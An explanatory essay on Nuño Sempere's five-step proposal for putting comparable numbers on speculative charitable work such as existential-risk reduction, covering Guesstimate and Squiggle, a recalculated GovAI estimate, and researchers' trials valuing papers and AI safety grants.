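# Nuño Sempere's Five Steps for Quantifying Speculative Interventions

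## What problem did the post address, and what are its five steps?

Nuño Sempere's February 2022 post *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* proposed a way to put comparable numbers on charitable projects whose benefits nobody can observe directly or soon. He called these projects speculative interventions, and the standard example is research meant to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Sempere, a forecaster, was then a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting. He now runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks. His readers came mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good.

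The post addresses the difficulty of comparing speculative interventions. For example, a donor might be choosing between two AI safety groups, one that studies what goes on inside neural networks and publishes papers, and another that drafts legislation and meets politicians. Both hope to make a catastrophe less likely, but the donor can't observe a prevented catastrophe and has no measure that covers both a paper and a bill. Sempere wrote that, in practice, people in this position choose by status, network effects or expert opinion.

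In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of how much a donation to a given AI safety charity reduces the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens replied that no evaluator publishes them, and Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, added that impressions spread by word of mouth because the field is so tight-knit. Lydia Nottingham (2025), in *GiveWell for AI safety*, spent about twenty hours on the same question. She found six nonprofits that were working on the safety of superintelligent systems and publicly seeking donations, but could not say how to rank them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advised donors to give where they have local knowledge and so provide social proof for others. Meanwhile, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that the field's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),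 gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026.

Sempere wrote mainly for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and for people who judge a donation by its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. His model was GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health and poverty. GiveWell first measures each charity's results in units that suit it, such as malaria deaths averted, and then converts them into a common unit, the doubling of one person's consumption for a year. This is expensive. By Sempere's figures, GiveWell spent around $8.5 million in 2020 to direct hundreds of millions. It could also build on a broad field of development research, and longtermism had nothing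 comparable. Funders did not even know how much good the last longtermist dollar would do, which they would need to know to judge whether a grant did enough good to be worth funding.

### The evaluations behind the proposal

The proposal is the eleventh post in Sempere's series *Estimating value*, and in most of the earlier posts he tries to estimate value by hand. In December 2020, in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, he rated the forum posts of Ozzie Gooen, QURI's founder. No unit existed for this, so he invented the quality-adjusted research paper. One unit is the value of a particularly valuable paper, and his example was "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A fairly valuable paper is worth a tenth of a unit, a particularly good blog post a hundredth, and a thoughtful comment a thousandth or less. A research agenda is worth ten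 to a hundred units, and Claude Shannon's founding paper of information theory a thousand or more.

Sempere checked the scale by asking himself what he would trade, and found that he would probably give up each example on it for ten of the kind below. The unit was arbitrary, but it let him compare each post with a fixed reference point instead of with every other post, which made the work easier. He could also move from a blog post to a foundational paper in tenfold steps. Guesstimate, Gooen's spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions, seemed to be worth more than everything else on the list combined. The ratings were still one person's impressions, and Gooen, who read a draft, warned that people tend to read more into such rubrics than they should.

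Sempere (2021) next applied the same unit, with explicit ranges, in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*. He valued a yearly review of AI alignment charities, by a writer who signs as Larks, at 40 to 800 thousandths of a paper. He valued each project only within its own field, because he had no way to trade a paper on AI alignment against a paper on food security. A few months later, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out whether GiveWell-style numbers were possible for whole organisations. He did not produce such numbers, because he never got the organisations into a common unit. He also reported significant errors in at least three of his ten prize-winner evaluations. The five steps are his plan for building what these attempts lacked.

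### Step 1: narrow units

A narrow unit is a measure made for one type of project. Sempere prefers additive units, in which twice as much is twice as good or bad, because they allow arithmetic: an evaluator can add up everything an organisation has produced and divide by what it spent. His first example comes from the pandemic. A microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID, and the white paper of the microCOVID project shows the sum for an imaginary week. Two trips to the grocery store at 25 each and two masked walks with friends at 1 each come to 52. The addition is an approximation, since nobody's chance of infection can pass 100% however many units pile up. The exact conversion is

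microCOVIDs = −1,000,000 × ln(1 − risk),

and for totals up to 100,000, a risk of about one in ten, plain addition stays within about 5% of it.

Many useful scores are not additive. For example, the Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened, with lower scores being better. Halving this score does not make a forecaster twice as useful, but the scores still show who is most accurate. Non-additive units are much easier to create, and a ranking is enough for some decisions.

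*An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (Sempere, 2021) offers a rough test of how crude a unit can be and still rank projects. Sempere drew 200 questions at random from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, rated each for its bearing on decisions, its fit for forecasters and the scope of its subject, and multiplied the three ratings. A question that bears on no decision scores zero whatever its other ratings; his example was the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. He conceded that the multiplication is inelegant. A question rated 3 for decisions and 1 for scope gets the same score as one rated 1 and 3, though the first may well be worth more. The index is therefore unreliable for ranking questions with similar scores. It can support the broader finding that most of the questions change no decisions, provided that one accepts Sempere's ratings, which he made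 alone.

A narrow unit also doesn't have to measure the final goal. If two programmes cost the same and one brings in more promising newcomers, a donor can prefer it without knowing what a newcomer is worth. For example, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) compares AI safety projects by the forecast probability that, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's work. This probability measures uptake rather than impact, but it can be estimated for most proposals in the field.

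### Step 2: evaluations that other people can build on

Evaluators then apply these units, and Sempere asks for three properties in their evaluations. An evaluation should be legible, so that a reader can check each component. It should include a measure of uncertainty, such as a 90% interval, which is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It should also be composable, so that someone else can use the result as an input to a larger calculation, such as the value of a whole organisation or cause.

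Sempere's own earlier work shows why the first two steps matter. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear war that blocks out the sun, had published a Guesstimate model of the value of its work. The model gave roughly 95% confidence that an extra dollar for this work did more good than an extra dollar for AI safety. Sempere disagreed with several inputs, substituted his own, and got roughly 50%. His result doesn't settle much about ALLFED, since his inputs were guesses too. But he could trace the disagreement to particular cells, and he credited the model with giving him something to disagree with.

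Explicit numbers also make an estimator's inconsistencies easier to notice. In the prize-winner evaluations, Sempere had credited new hires at ALLFED with 10 to 50 thousandths of a paper a month, while his figures for an AI safety organisation implied 2 to 15 thousandths per person. He noticed the gap, offered two explanations (both estimates might be right, or ALLFED might have been about five times as valuable when it was starting to grow) and left the matter open. If the assessments had been verbal, probably nobody would have remarked on the difference.

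GiveWell met only part of this standard. Sempere objected that it did not use explicit distributions and that nobody could simply extend its calculations to another field. The closest precedents he knew were a list of promising interventions from the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank, and Gordon Irlam's *Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy*. Each covers many kinds of project and gives a numerical estimate for each one, but he thought the guide lacked depth, the list covered only mainstream causes, and both were somewhat out of date.

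### Step 3: general units and conversion factors

A donor can use narrow units to compare one malaria charity with another. Comparing a malaria charity with a cash-transfer charity requires a general unit, which can measure many types of project, and a conversion factor, which estimates how much of the general unit one narrow unit is worth. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years of life weighted by health, as a general unit. For work on existential risk, the natural unit is a basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk removed.

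Sempere gives two conversion factors as examples. The first is that a tonne of methane does as much harm over a hundred years as about thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a project that prevents ten tonnes of methane prevents 300 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The Sixth Assessment of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, puts the factor at 29.8 for methane from fossil sources and 27.0 for other methane. The second comes from GiveWell, which valued saving the life of a child under five at 117 doublings of a person's yearly consumption. GiveWell's spreadsheet of the time, *Moral weights and discount rate*, lists 117 for a malaria death under five and 83 for one at five or older.

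The methane factor follows from physics once someone has picked a time horizon, but the 117 depends on what people value and has changed a lot. GiveWell (2025) reports that in early 2019, when it relied on its staff's judgement, it valued a child's life at 48 doublings. It raised the figure to 100 after a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Today it uses 127 for children aged one to four and 134 for a five-year-old, and it calls its approach unsatisfactory. If the best-funded evaluator in the field has more than doubled a central conversion factor in six years, the factors that longtermists need are unlikely to be firmer.

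Sempere's scheme depends on separating uncertainty about how much a project produces, such as how many deaths it prevents or how many basis points of risk it removes, from uncertainty about how good that result is compared with other things. He wants the first kind kept in the narrow units and the second in the conversion factors, so that two people who disagree about values can still share one estimate of what a project did.

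GiveWell separates the two in the same way. It estimates that averting the death of a child under five with malaria nets costs about $7,000, and that doubling a household's consumption for a year with cash transfers costs about $1,200. Those are judgements about evidence. Which is the better use of money is a moral question, but the estimates narrow it. Leaving other benefits aside, nets are better for anyone who values the child's life above about six household-years of doubled consumption. Even GiveWell's old weight of 48, which counts doublings for a single person, exceeds that threshold for households of up to eight. The ranking can therefore stay the same even when the conversion factor is very uncertain.

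With existential risk the amount is as hard to pin down as the worth. Nobody can observe a basis point of averted risk. Sempere suggests that forecasters estimate the risk with and without the project, and concedes that forecasting systems were too weak to do it reliably. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, showed what a first pass might look like in a discussion started by Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Larsen's unit was the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, so that a hundred microdooms make a basis point. He gave a campaign for a law on frontier AI training a 4% chance of success and guessed that the law would cut the risk by one percentage point:

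0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

For a year of work by an average scholar in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he assumed that the field had solved 1% of the problem in 3,000 person-years, and that a full solution would be half of what a good outcome requires:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or a little under two microdooms.

The donor's opening choice between a bill and a researcher can now be compared in one unit. Larsen called both estimates terrible, though better than nothing. He also left out the cost of each project, so a donor can't yet tell from the 240-fold gap which one would do more good per dollar.

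Each conversion widens the interval. An evaluator may know quite exactly how much gas a factory emitted, less exactly its CO2-equivalent, and hardly at all how many years of healthy life it destroys. Sempere was unsure whether this would matter in practice, because two estimates can each span several orders of magnitude while one is still clearly the better bet. His intuition from forecasting was that after studying two projects properly, an evaluator could reasonably be 70% to 85% confident about which is better more often than close to 50%. Where the uncertainty is too large to compare projects, he would spend money on research, or on grants chosen partly for the information they would produce.

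When no conversion factor is available, an evaluator can use money or relative values instead. In the Metaculus exercise, Sempere assumed for the sake of argument that good forecasts on each of his ten top-scoring questions were worth $2,000 a year, and scaled that up to about $225,000 a year for the whole platform. The price people are willing to pay is quick to find but reflects their biases. Relative values state the worth of one project as a multiple of another's. For example, an evaluator can assign a middling paper a value of 1 and judge the others against it. QURI's later trials with researchers used this method.

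### Step 4: crucial considerations

The more two projects differ, the more comparing them depends on abstract questions, such as how much an animal's welfare counts against a person's, how heavily to discount the future, and whether faster economic growth is good. Such questions are crucial considerations if their answers could greatly change, or even reverse, a project's value. Dealing with them is by far the hardest of the five steps.

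Sempere thinks research or better long-range forecasting might answer some of the questions, such as the return on the best available investments. Others depend on values, so he would let users enter their own, such as a discount rate or a ratio between the worth of a chicken's life and a human's, and have the tool recalculate everything. Food Impacts, a website that ranks animal products by the harm they do, already worked like this. In GiveWell's spreadsheet, users could change the worth of a life relative to a doubling of consumption, but not the assumption that every doubling is worth the same, whether it takes someone from $200 a year to $400 or from $20,000 to $40,000. Sempere wanted tools that let users replace that assumption too, more like computer programs than spreadsheets.

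### Step 5: scale

If the evaluations prove useful, Sempere says people should make many more of them. One way is to hire researchers. Another is to have a crowd of forecasters predict what a thorough evaluation would conclude, and to carry out that evaluation only some of the time. This gives the forecasters a reason to be accurate, at a fraction of the cost of evaluating everything thoroughly. A third is to automate the work with templates and pipelines or with machine learning. Sempere compares the result to a hedge fund, where traders rely on analysts, programmers and specialised software. He also saw a use for very large numbers of low-effort evaluations, similar to customer reviews. His search engine for forecasts, Metaforecast, rated quality on a rough one-to-five scale, and he found even that useful in practice.

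### What the numbers have to beat

Sempere responded to the complaint that expected-value calculations can mislead by saying that they "just have to be better than the alternative", meaning whatever people would otherwise have used to decide. This is a lower standard than accuracy, but a fair one, since a grantmaker who refuses to calculate still has to choose. Whether the calculations meet it is an empirical question, and in 2022 he had no comparison of decisions made with and without them to show that they did.

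Most of what Sempere described did not exist yet either. The essay contains no finished evaluation or worked model. Near the end, it mentions Guesstimate and Squiggle (QURI's small programming language for calculating with probability distributions) as examples of the tools QURI had begun to build. Sempere warned that the whole effort "could easily be worth nothing if decision-makers don't use these tools", and he closed by asking grantmakers whether they would use them.

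## How do Guesstimate and Squiggle turn guesses into an estimate?

Sempere wanted people to combine evaluations that consist of ranges, which are awkward to calculate with by hand. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together exaggerates the uncertainty, because several guesses will rarely all be too high at once. People usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, does the calculation with those values, repeats this thousands of times and shows how the answers are spread.

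Few people did this in 2015, because the tools were mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistics packages that were hard to learn. In December of that year, Gooen (2015) announced Guesstimate, a free spreadsheet that runs in a web browser. He had quit his job about four months earlier to build it. The first version ran about 5,000 samples for each calculation. Within hours of the launch, a reader used it to model how much one more AI safety researcher would reduce the risk of extinction.

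### From a spreadsheet to a language

Guesstimate works well for small models but can fail on larger ones. QURI built Squiggle to address this and opened it to the public in 2022. *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* calls it "Guesstimate as a programming language", and its main advantage is that users can write functions. The announcement gives the example of estimating the number of piano tuners in New York. In a spreadsheet, an estimate for 2022 takes a handful of cells, and each later year takes a handful more. In Squiggle, the user writes the city's population as a function of time and can then estimate the number of tuners in any year. A grantmaker could likewise write the value of a fellowship as a function of its size and apply the function to every fellowship that applies for funding.

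Squiggle models are also plain text, so several people can edit one and keep a record of every change. The language is free, so outsiders can check a funder's model without buying software. But QURI warned that Squiggle was harder to use than Guesstimate, especially for non-programmers, and probably had mathematical bugs. Squiggle also can't do Bayesian inference, so it can calculate a result from guesses but can't use data to revise them.

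In March 2023, Sempere concluded in *Some estimation work in the horizon* that estimating a project's value all the way to a final unit such as existential risk generally takes too much effort, unless people build the estimates from reusable parts. Squiggle's early-access version, however, had almost no support for libraries of shared code. When QURI later launched Squiggle Hub, a website for publishing models, users who wanted part of someone else's model still had to copy and paste it.

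QURI now runs Guesstimate, though Gooen and his cofounder stopped actively developing it once they had built the features users most wanted. In 2022, QURI expected Squiggle to reach version 1.0 within three to twenty months, but in early 2026 Longterm Wiki still listed version 0.10.0, from January 2025, as the current one. It also listed a companion tool that uses a language model to write Squiggle code.

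### What "1 to 10" means

Squiggle turns "1 to 10" into a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 1 to 10. A lognormal distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail, and the logarithms of its values follow a bell curve. Guesstimate's *Input types* recommends this distribution for quantities that must be positive and are more likely to lie near the low end of the range. It also places the two numbers at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as Squiggle does.

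The median of such a range is lower than the midpoint between its ends. For "1 to 10", the median is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2, while the midpoint is 5.5. The mean is about 4.0 because the long tail raises it. One researcher who gave both single numbers and Squiggle ranges for the same set of grants found that the two did not match well, and suspected that the skew was the cause.

A small case shows how the tools combine two ranges. Suppose that a project produces 10 to 100 narrow units, and that each is worth 0.1 to 10 general units. In Squiggle:

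```
units = 10 to 100
factor = 0.1 to 10
units * factor
```

One draw might give 25 units and a factor of 3, which multiply to 75. The next might give 60 and 0.4, which multiply to 24. After enough draws, the median settles near 32 and the 90% interval runs from about 2.4 to 415.

For lognormals there is also an exact answer. The medians multiply: 31.6 × 1 = 31.6. The spreads combine on a logarithmic scale, like the sides of a right triangle. The first range extends half a power of ten either side of its median and the second a full power of ten, so the product extends

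√(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 powers of ten,

a factor of about 13 in each direction. Multiplying the ends together would have given 1 to 1,000. The conversion factor causes most of the spread, so better data on the project's output would hardly narrow the result.

This calculation assumes that the two inputs are independent. If an evaluator who overrates the output also tends to overrate the conversion factor, the true interval is wider, reaching 1 to 1,000 if the two errors are perfectly correlated.

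### The GovAI estimate

Sempere published a worked estimate of this kind in September 2022. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, he had asked researchers to compare grants with one another. He wanted to show an alternative, which was to write out how a grantee might reduce existential risk and estimate each step. He chose GovAI, an AI governance research centre that was part of Oxford University when it received its 2018 grant, because it had published a clear account of how it hoped to have an impact.

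In Sempere's chain of steps, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, this happens in Britain, the builder is DeepMind (the London AI company that Google owns), and GovAI's influence makes a good outcome more likely. He first gave each step a single number, then replaced the numbers with ranges and ran the model in Squiggle.

| Step | Single number | Squiggle range | Mean of the range |
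|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| Rise in the chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| **Product, recalculated** | **16.2 basis points** | | **5.2 basis points** |

A lognormal is an odd choice for a probability because its tail extends above 1. Sempere cut off everything above 1 and noted in the code that he should have used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. Guesstimate produces a beta distribution when a user types "1 in 5".

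The last two columns and the bottom row are a recalculation from the inputs that Sempere printed, and the results differ from his. For the single numbers,

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162,

which is 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points. The post gives 8.1, exactly half. Sempere had listed an initial 50% chance of a good outcome, and multiplying by that as well produces his figure. But the rise from 50% to 55% is already five percentage points, so the extra 50% shouldn't be there.

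For the Squiggle version, Sempere gave the reduction as 0.52%, or 52 basis points. The recalculated mean is 0.052%, so a misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. Random variation between runs can't explain a tenfold gap, because with Squiggle's default of 1,000 samples, this model's mean would typically be off by about 12%. A few lines later, he gave the reduction as 0.72%, without explanation.

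The recalculated median is about 1.1 basis points, with a 90% interval from roughly 0.06 to 21. The mean is nearly five times the median because about half of it comes from the highest 5% of draws, in which several inputs are high at once. Someone who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean, but should know that it depends heavily on those draws.

Sempere wrote that his second result was about six times the first, and that differences of around an order of magnitude were not surprising in work like this. With the arithmetic corrected, the second is about a third of the first. This difference comes from the inputs, mainly because he changed his mind about the size of GovAI's influence while writing the ranges.

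The episode is evidence both for and against explicit models. Because Sempere showed every step, a reader can find the errors in a few minutes with a calculator. But he had thanked seven people for their comments, and the published post still contained the errors. If evaluators expect honest estimates to differ tenfold, a tenfold error won't stand out to them.

### What a basis point is worth

Sempere then converted the result into money, using Linch Zhang's suggestion in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...* (2021) of paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. At 72 basis points, GovAI's work would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At the recalculated mean of 5.2, it would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, about a fourteenth as much, and at the median, $110 million to $1.1 billion.

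Sempere concluded that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity because its budget was far below its estimated value. That conclusion survives the correction. The 2018 grant that prompted the example was $429,770, and even the lowest corrected mean is more than a thousand times that, though the model values GovAI's influence as a whole and the grant paid for only part of its work. The conclusion still depends on the inputs and on the price, which is shaky.

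Zhang had called these thoughts "very fragile" from the start. Zhang was comfortable funding projects at $100 million per basis point if the estimate of their effect was resilient, but leaned weakly against funding them at $1 billion. The lower figure came from working backwards from a single unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. In the same month that Sempere used this range, Zhang added a warning that the numbers were off-the-cuff and that large decisions based on them could start an information cascade, in which people repeat a figure because others have used it. The worry had some basis, since Thomas Kwa, another effective altruist, had derived a set of prices for the movement's projects from Zhang's estimate.

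Sempere later came to doubt such prices too. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he had written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, Sempere (2026) suspects that many people confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what a funder should pay for it. He compares this to buying headphones. He estimates that good ones bring him at least $6,000 of value, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, he argues, a funder with a limited budget should look for the cheapest basis points of risk reduction, however valuable each one is.

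Sempere divided his estimate of the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by his estimate of the total risk (7% to 30%). This gives about $5.4 million per basis point, the price at which the whole budget would just remove the whole risk. At that price, the recalculated mean for GovAI is worth about $28 million. Sempere meant the figure as an ambitious bar. A project that misses it may still deserve money, and he would reject one outright only at around $3 billion per basis point. Using this price instead of Zhang's lowers the valuation by a factor of about 19 to 185, a larger effect than all the arithmetic errors combined.

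### The missing pathway

The forecaster Eli Lifland, commenting on the post, thought the estimate was too optimistic. He trusted it even less than most rough calculations because it left out field-building, such as drawing new people into AI governance. He considered field-building GovAI's main route to impact and believed that GovAI did too.

In reply, Sempere defended his most important input, the five-point rise. He had based it mostly on Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, becoming head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, which matched GovAI's stated aim of having people in positions where they could put safety strategies into practice. He admitted this was crude and that a better estimate might be anywhere from under half a point to more than five, but he thought even a handwavy number was meaningful.

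This is a fair defence of the route he modelled, but it doesn't address the complaint that he left out field-building. If field-building does good, including it could raise the total, even if Lifland was also right that the DeepMind route is overstated. The interval of 0.06 to 21 basis points covers only Sempere's doubts about his four inputs, so it shouldn't be read as a 90% interval for GovAI's total effect.

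### Ranges or single numbers?

Another commenter doubted that ranges were worth the effort and would have asked the researchers only for each grant's expected value. Distributions are slower to produce and easier to misread, and the commenter thought they had added little. The GovAI model gives this view some support. The mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, so multiplying the last column of the table by hand gives the same answer as Squiggle.

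The commenter was also unsure what the distributions stood for. If a research direction has an 80% chance of being misguided and useless and a 20% chance of being relevant, should the estimator multiply the whole range by 0.2, or spread it out with most of the probability near zero?

Sempere answered that it depends on the question. To estimate the range of possible impacts, the estimator should use a mixture, with an 80% chance of zero and a 20% chance of a draw from the range for useful research. The expected value is the mean of that mixture. In an invented example, the research would be worth 10 to 100 units if relevant, with a mean of about 40, so the expected value is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Multiplying the range by 0.2 gives "2 to 20", which also has a mean of 8. But "2 to 20" is badly wrong as a forecast of the research's actual value, which has only about a 5% chance of falling in that range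 because it is zero most of the time and usually above 20 otherwise.

Sempere thought distributions were the right format because they also allow other calculations. They show which inputs affect the result most, reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and let a funder calculate the value of information, meaning how much it is worth to learn more before deciding. Suppose the funder in the example could instead support a safe project worth 10 units. Going by expected values alone, the funder would choose the safe project, 10 against 8. The mixture, unlike the 8 alone, lets the funder calculate the value of first finding out whether the research direction is sound. There is a one in five chance that it is, in which case the funder gets about 40 units. Otherwise, the funder supports the safe project and gets 10. The average is 16, which is 6 more than the safe project alone, so finding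 out is worth up to 6 units.

Using distributions instead of single numbers can also change the conclusion. Sempere's example was *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper on why humanity sees no sign of aliens. Multiplying best guesses suggests a galaxy with many civilisations, while distributions show that the average number can be high even if there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone. The commenter accepted that case and proposed a compromise for grants. Before a grant is made, people would give a distribution over the single number they expect to assign it afterwards, so that it would be clear what the distribution described. Sempere conceded that distributions take time to learn and that single numbers might have been better for his own experiment, but he still thought longtermists should aim for distributions.

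## What happened when researchers valued papers and AI safety grants this way?

The first test came a month after the five steps. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers he respected to value 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on a web forum to Shannon's founding paper of information theory. Each person spent one to two hours on the task. Sempere hoped to average their answers into a shared unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how much the group would value a new project, and funders could act on the predictions.

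### Fifteen documents

The participants used an app that showed them two documents at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. The app sorted the documents as it went, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but the multiples they gave could still contradict each other.

Sempere gave a paper called "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" the value 1 and valued everything else relative to it. Often several chains of comparisons linked a document to this reference. In his example, one chain makes a document 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times as valuable as the reference, another makes it 5 × 4 = 20 times as valuable, and the direct comparison gives 25. He combined them with a geometric mean:

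(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31.

The participants put the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about the sizes of the gaps. Individuals' own answers were also inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin answered 33 when the app showed the two side by side. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet one of his ratios came to 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 126,000 times the worst, while Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion.

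Some of this was confusion about the question, because several participants weren't sure what "value" meant. Sempere later decided he should have specified whether he wanted a document's total value or only the difference it made. Linch Zhang, another participant, had little intuition for that difference without long thought, because it can depend on whether a report changed a particular funder's decision.

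Leech defended his enormous range by arguing that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has 100,000 times the readers of a wiki stub, deals with an issue over 1,000 times as important and makes 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying these factors gives a difference of eleven orders of magnitude. Whether or not he was right, his argument was more useful than the number he had typed into the app, because someone else could dispute each factor.

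Sempere had expected the average to be a good guess at the truth, and the trial made him more sceptical. He now wanted better ways to collect and combine judgements before he built a forecasting system on them. He also guessed that funders' preferences were just as inconsistent, but the trial did not test this.

### A second look at the same answers

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data and came away more impressed. Moss treated each answer as the ratio of two underlying values, multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

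log(answer) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error.

Ordinary linear regression can then estimate all the values at once, and the typical size of the error measures how inconsistent a person is. For five of the six participants, a typical answer was off by a factor of two to three. Leech's answers were off by a factor of about nine, but after Moss removed four of Leech's 36 answers, the rest were as consistent as the other participants' answers. Moss's fitted values for Leech span about nine orders of magnitude instead of 12.6, so part of the original spread came from the way Sempere had combined the answers.

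Moss put the agreement among the six at 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement, but easy cases raise that score. Anyone would place Shannon's paper far above a forum comment, for example. When values span seven or eight orders of magnitude, people can score 0.70 and still disagree roughly tenfold about a typical document, which would matter to a funder choosing between two decent papers. Even after Moss pooled all six people's answers, the 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the reference.

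Moss and Sempere also disagreed about consistency. Sempere suggested that participants revise their answers until they were consistent, and only then discuss them. Moss advised against trying to be consistent, because people who do so let their earlier answers shape their later ones, and the errors no longer average out. Moss also doubted that asking for ranges was worthwhile, since contradictions between simple answers already show how uncertain a person is.

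### Nine grants

In September 2022, Sempere repeated the exercise with the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Four of the six participants had also taken part in March. This time they gave ranges, and he asked more precisely how much good each grant had done compared with a world in which Open Philanthropy had not made it. So a grant to an excellent project could be worth little if another funder would have paid for it.

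Participants first used the app. They then filled in a tree that compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%, which made it possible to convert every value in the tree into a reduction in existential risk.

Five people each used both methods to value the same nine grants, so each person's two results for a grant should have been similar. But by a count of Sempere's published results, a person's two 90% intervals didn't overlap in 19 of the 45 cases. When two intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them excludes the true value. If the intervals were well calibrated, that should happen at most 20% of the time, or in about nine of 45 cases.

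The most likely explanation is that people were overconfident, but Sempere's processing of their answers may have contributed. Some participants thought a grant might have done harm, and the geometric mean he used to combine answers doesn't work with negative numbers. The failures were also unevenly spread, with six for one participant and only one for another.

After seeing both sets of results, the participants gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour, and then each divided roughly 100 units of value among them. This time they mostly agreed. For the GovAI grant, all six people's ranges overlapped, but only between 48 and 54. One person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Another, whose range was 48 to 90, was fairly sure that the grant accounted for about half of the total value or more, while a third, whose range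 was −16 to 54, thought it might have been harmful.

Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. The participants might have learned from each other or given in to group pressure. They had also all received a briefing that contained some of his opinions of the grants. He wasn't particularly worried about this, and compared it to forecasters starting from a base rate. Lifland objected that he would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and that Sempere naturally thought the briefing was accurate because the opinions in it were his. Lifland's objection seems right. If everyone has read the same opinions, their agreement is poor evidence that the opinions are true. A separate group working independently would have been a better check, as Sempere suggested.

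The published figures had problems too. A commenter noticed that the combined range for one grant went down to −73, though no individual had gone below −2.4. One participant's range for the same grant was 250 to 320, but their median was 35, and all the grants together were supposed to add up to about 100.

One participant called the results "clearly mediocre" but remained enthusiastic about relative values, provided people found cleverer ways to collect them. Another became sceptical of pairwise comparisons and thought the later agreement came from common sense and moving points between grants. Lifland preferred in-depth studies of whole organisations or research agendas to shallow estimates of every grant.

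Sempere came to favour relative values for fairly minor decisions and an explicit pathway, like his GovAI model, for important ones. An explicit model takes longer, but other people can challenge its parts. He still saw one advantage in relative values, which he credited to Gooen. They may still hold after people change what they care about. If a funder decides that the future is a thousand times larger than it had thought, the ratio between two similar grants may stay the same even though every absolute estimate changes.

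### Research years

Other people have since built narrow units for AI safety. The most elaborate is the quality-adjusted research year, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers to the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses it to measure programmes. One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten units and a PhD student's as a tenth of a unit.

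The post begins with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do will work for 58 years on topics that they would otherwise have ignored. The programme produces

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years,

or 58 per million dollars. The full model then adjusts for ability, relevance, productivity and the chance of leaving the field. It also treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed.

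| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

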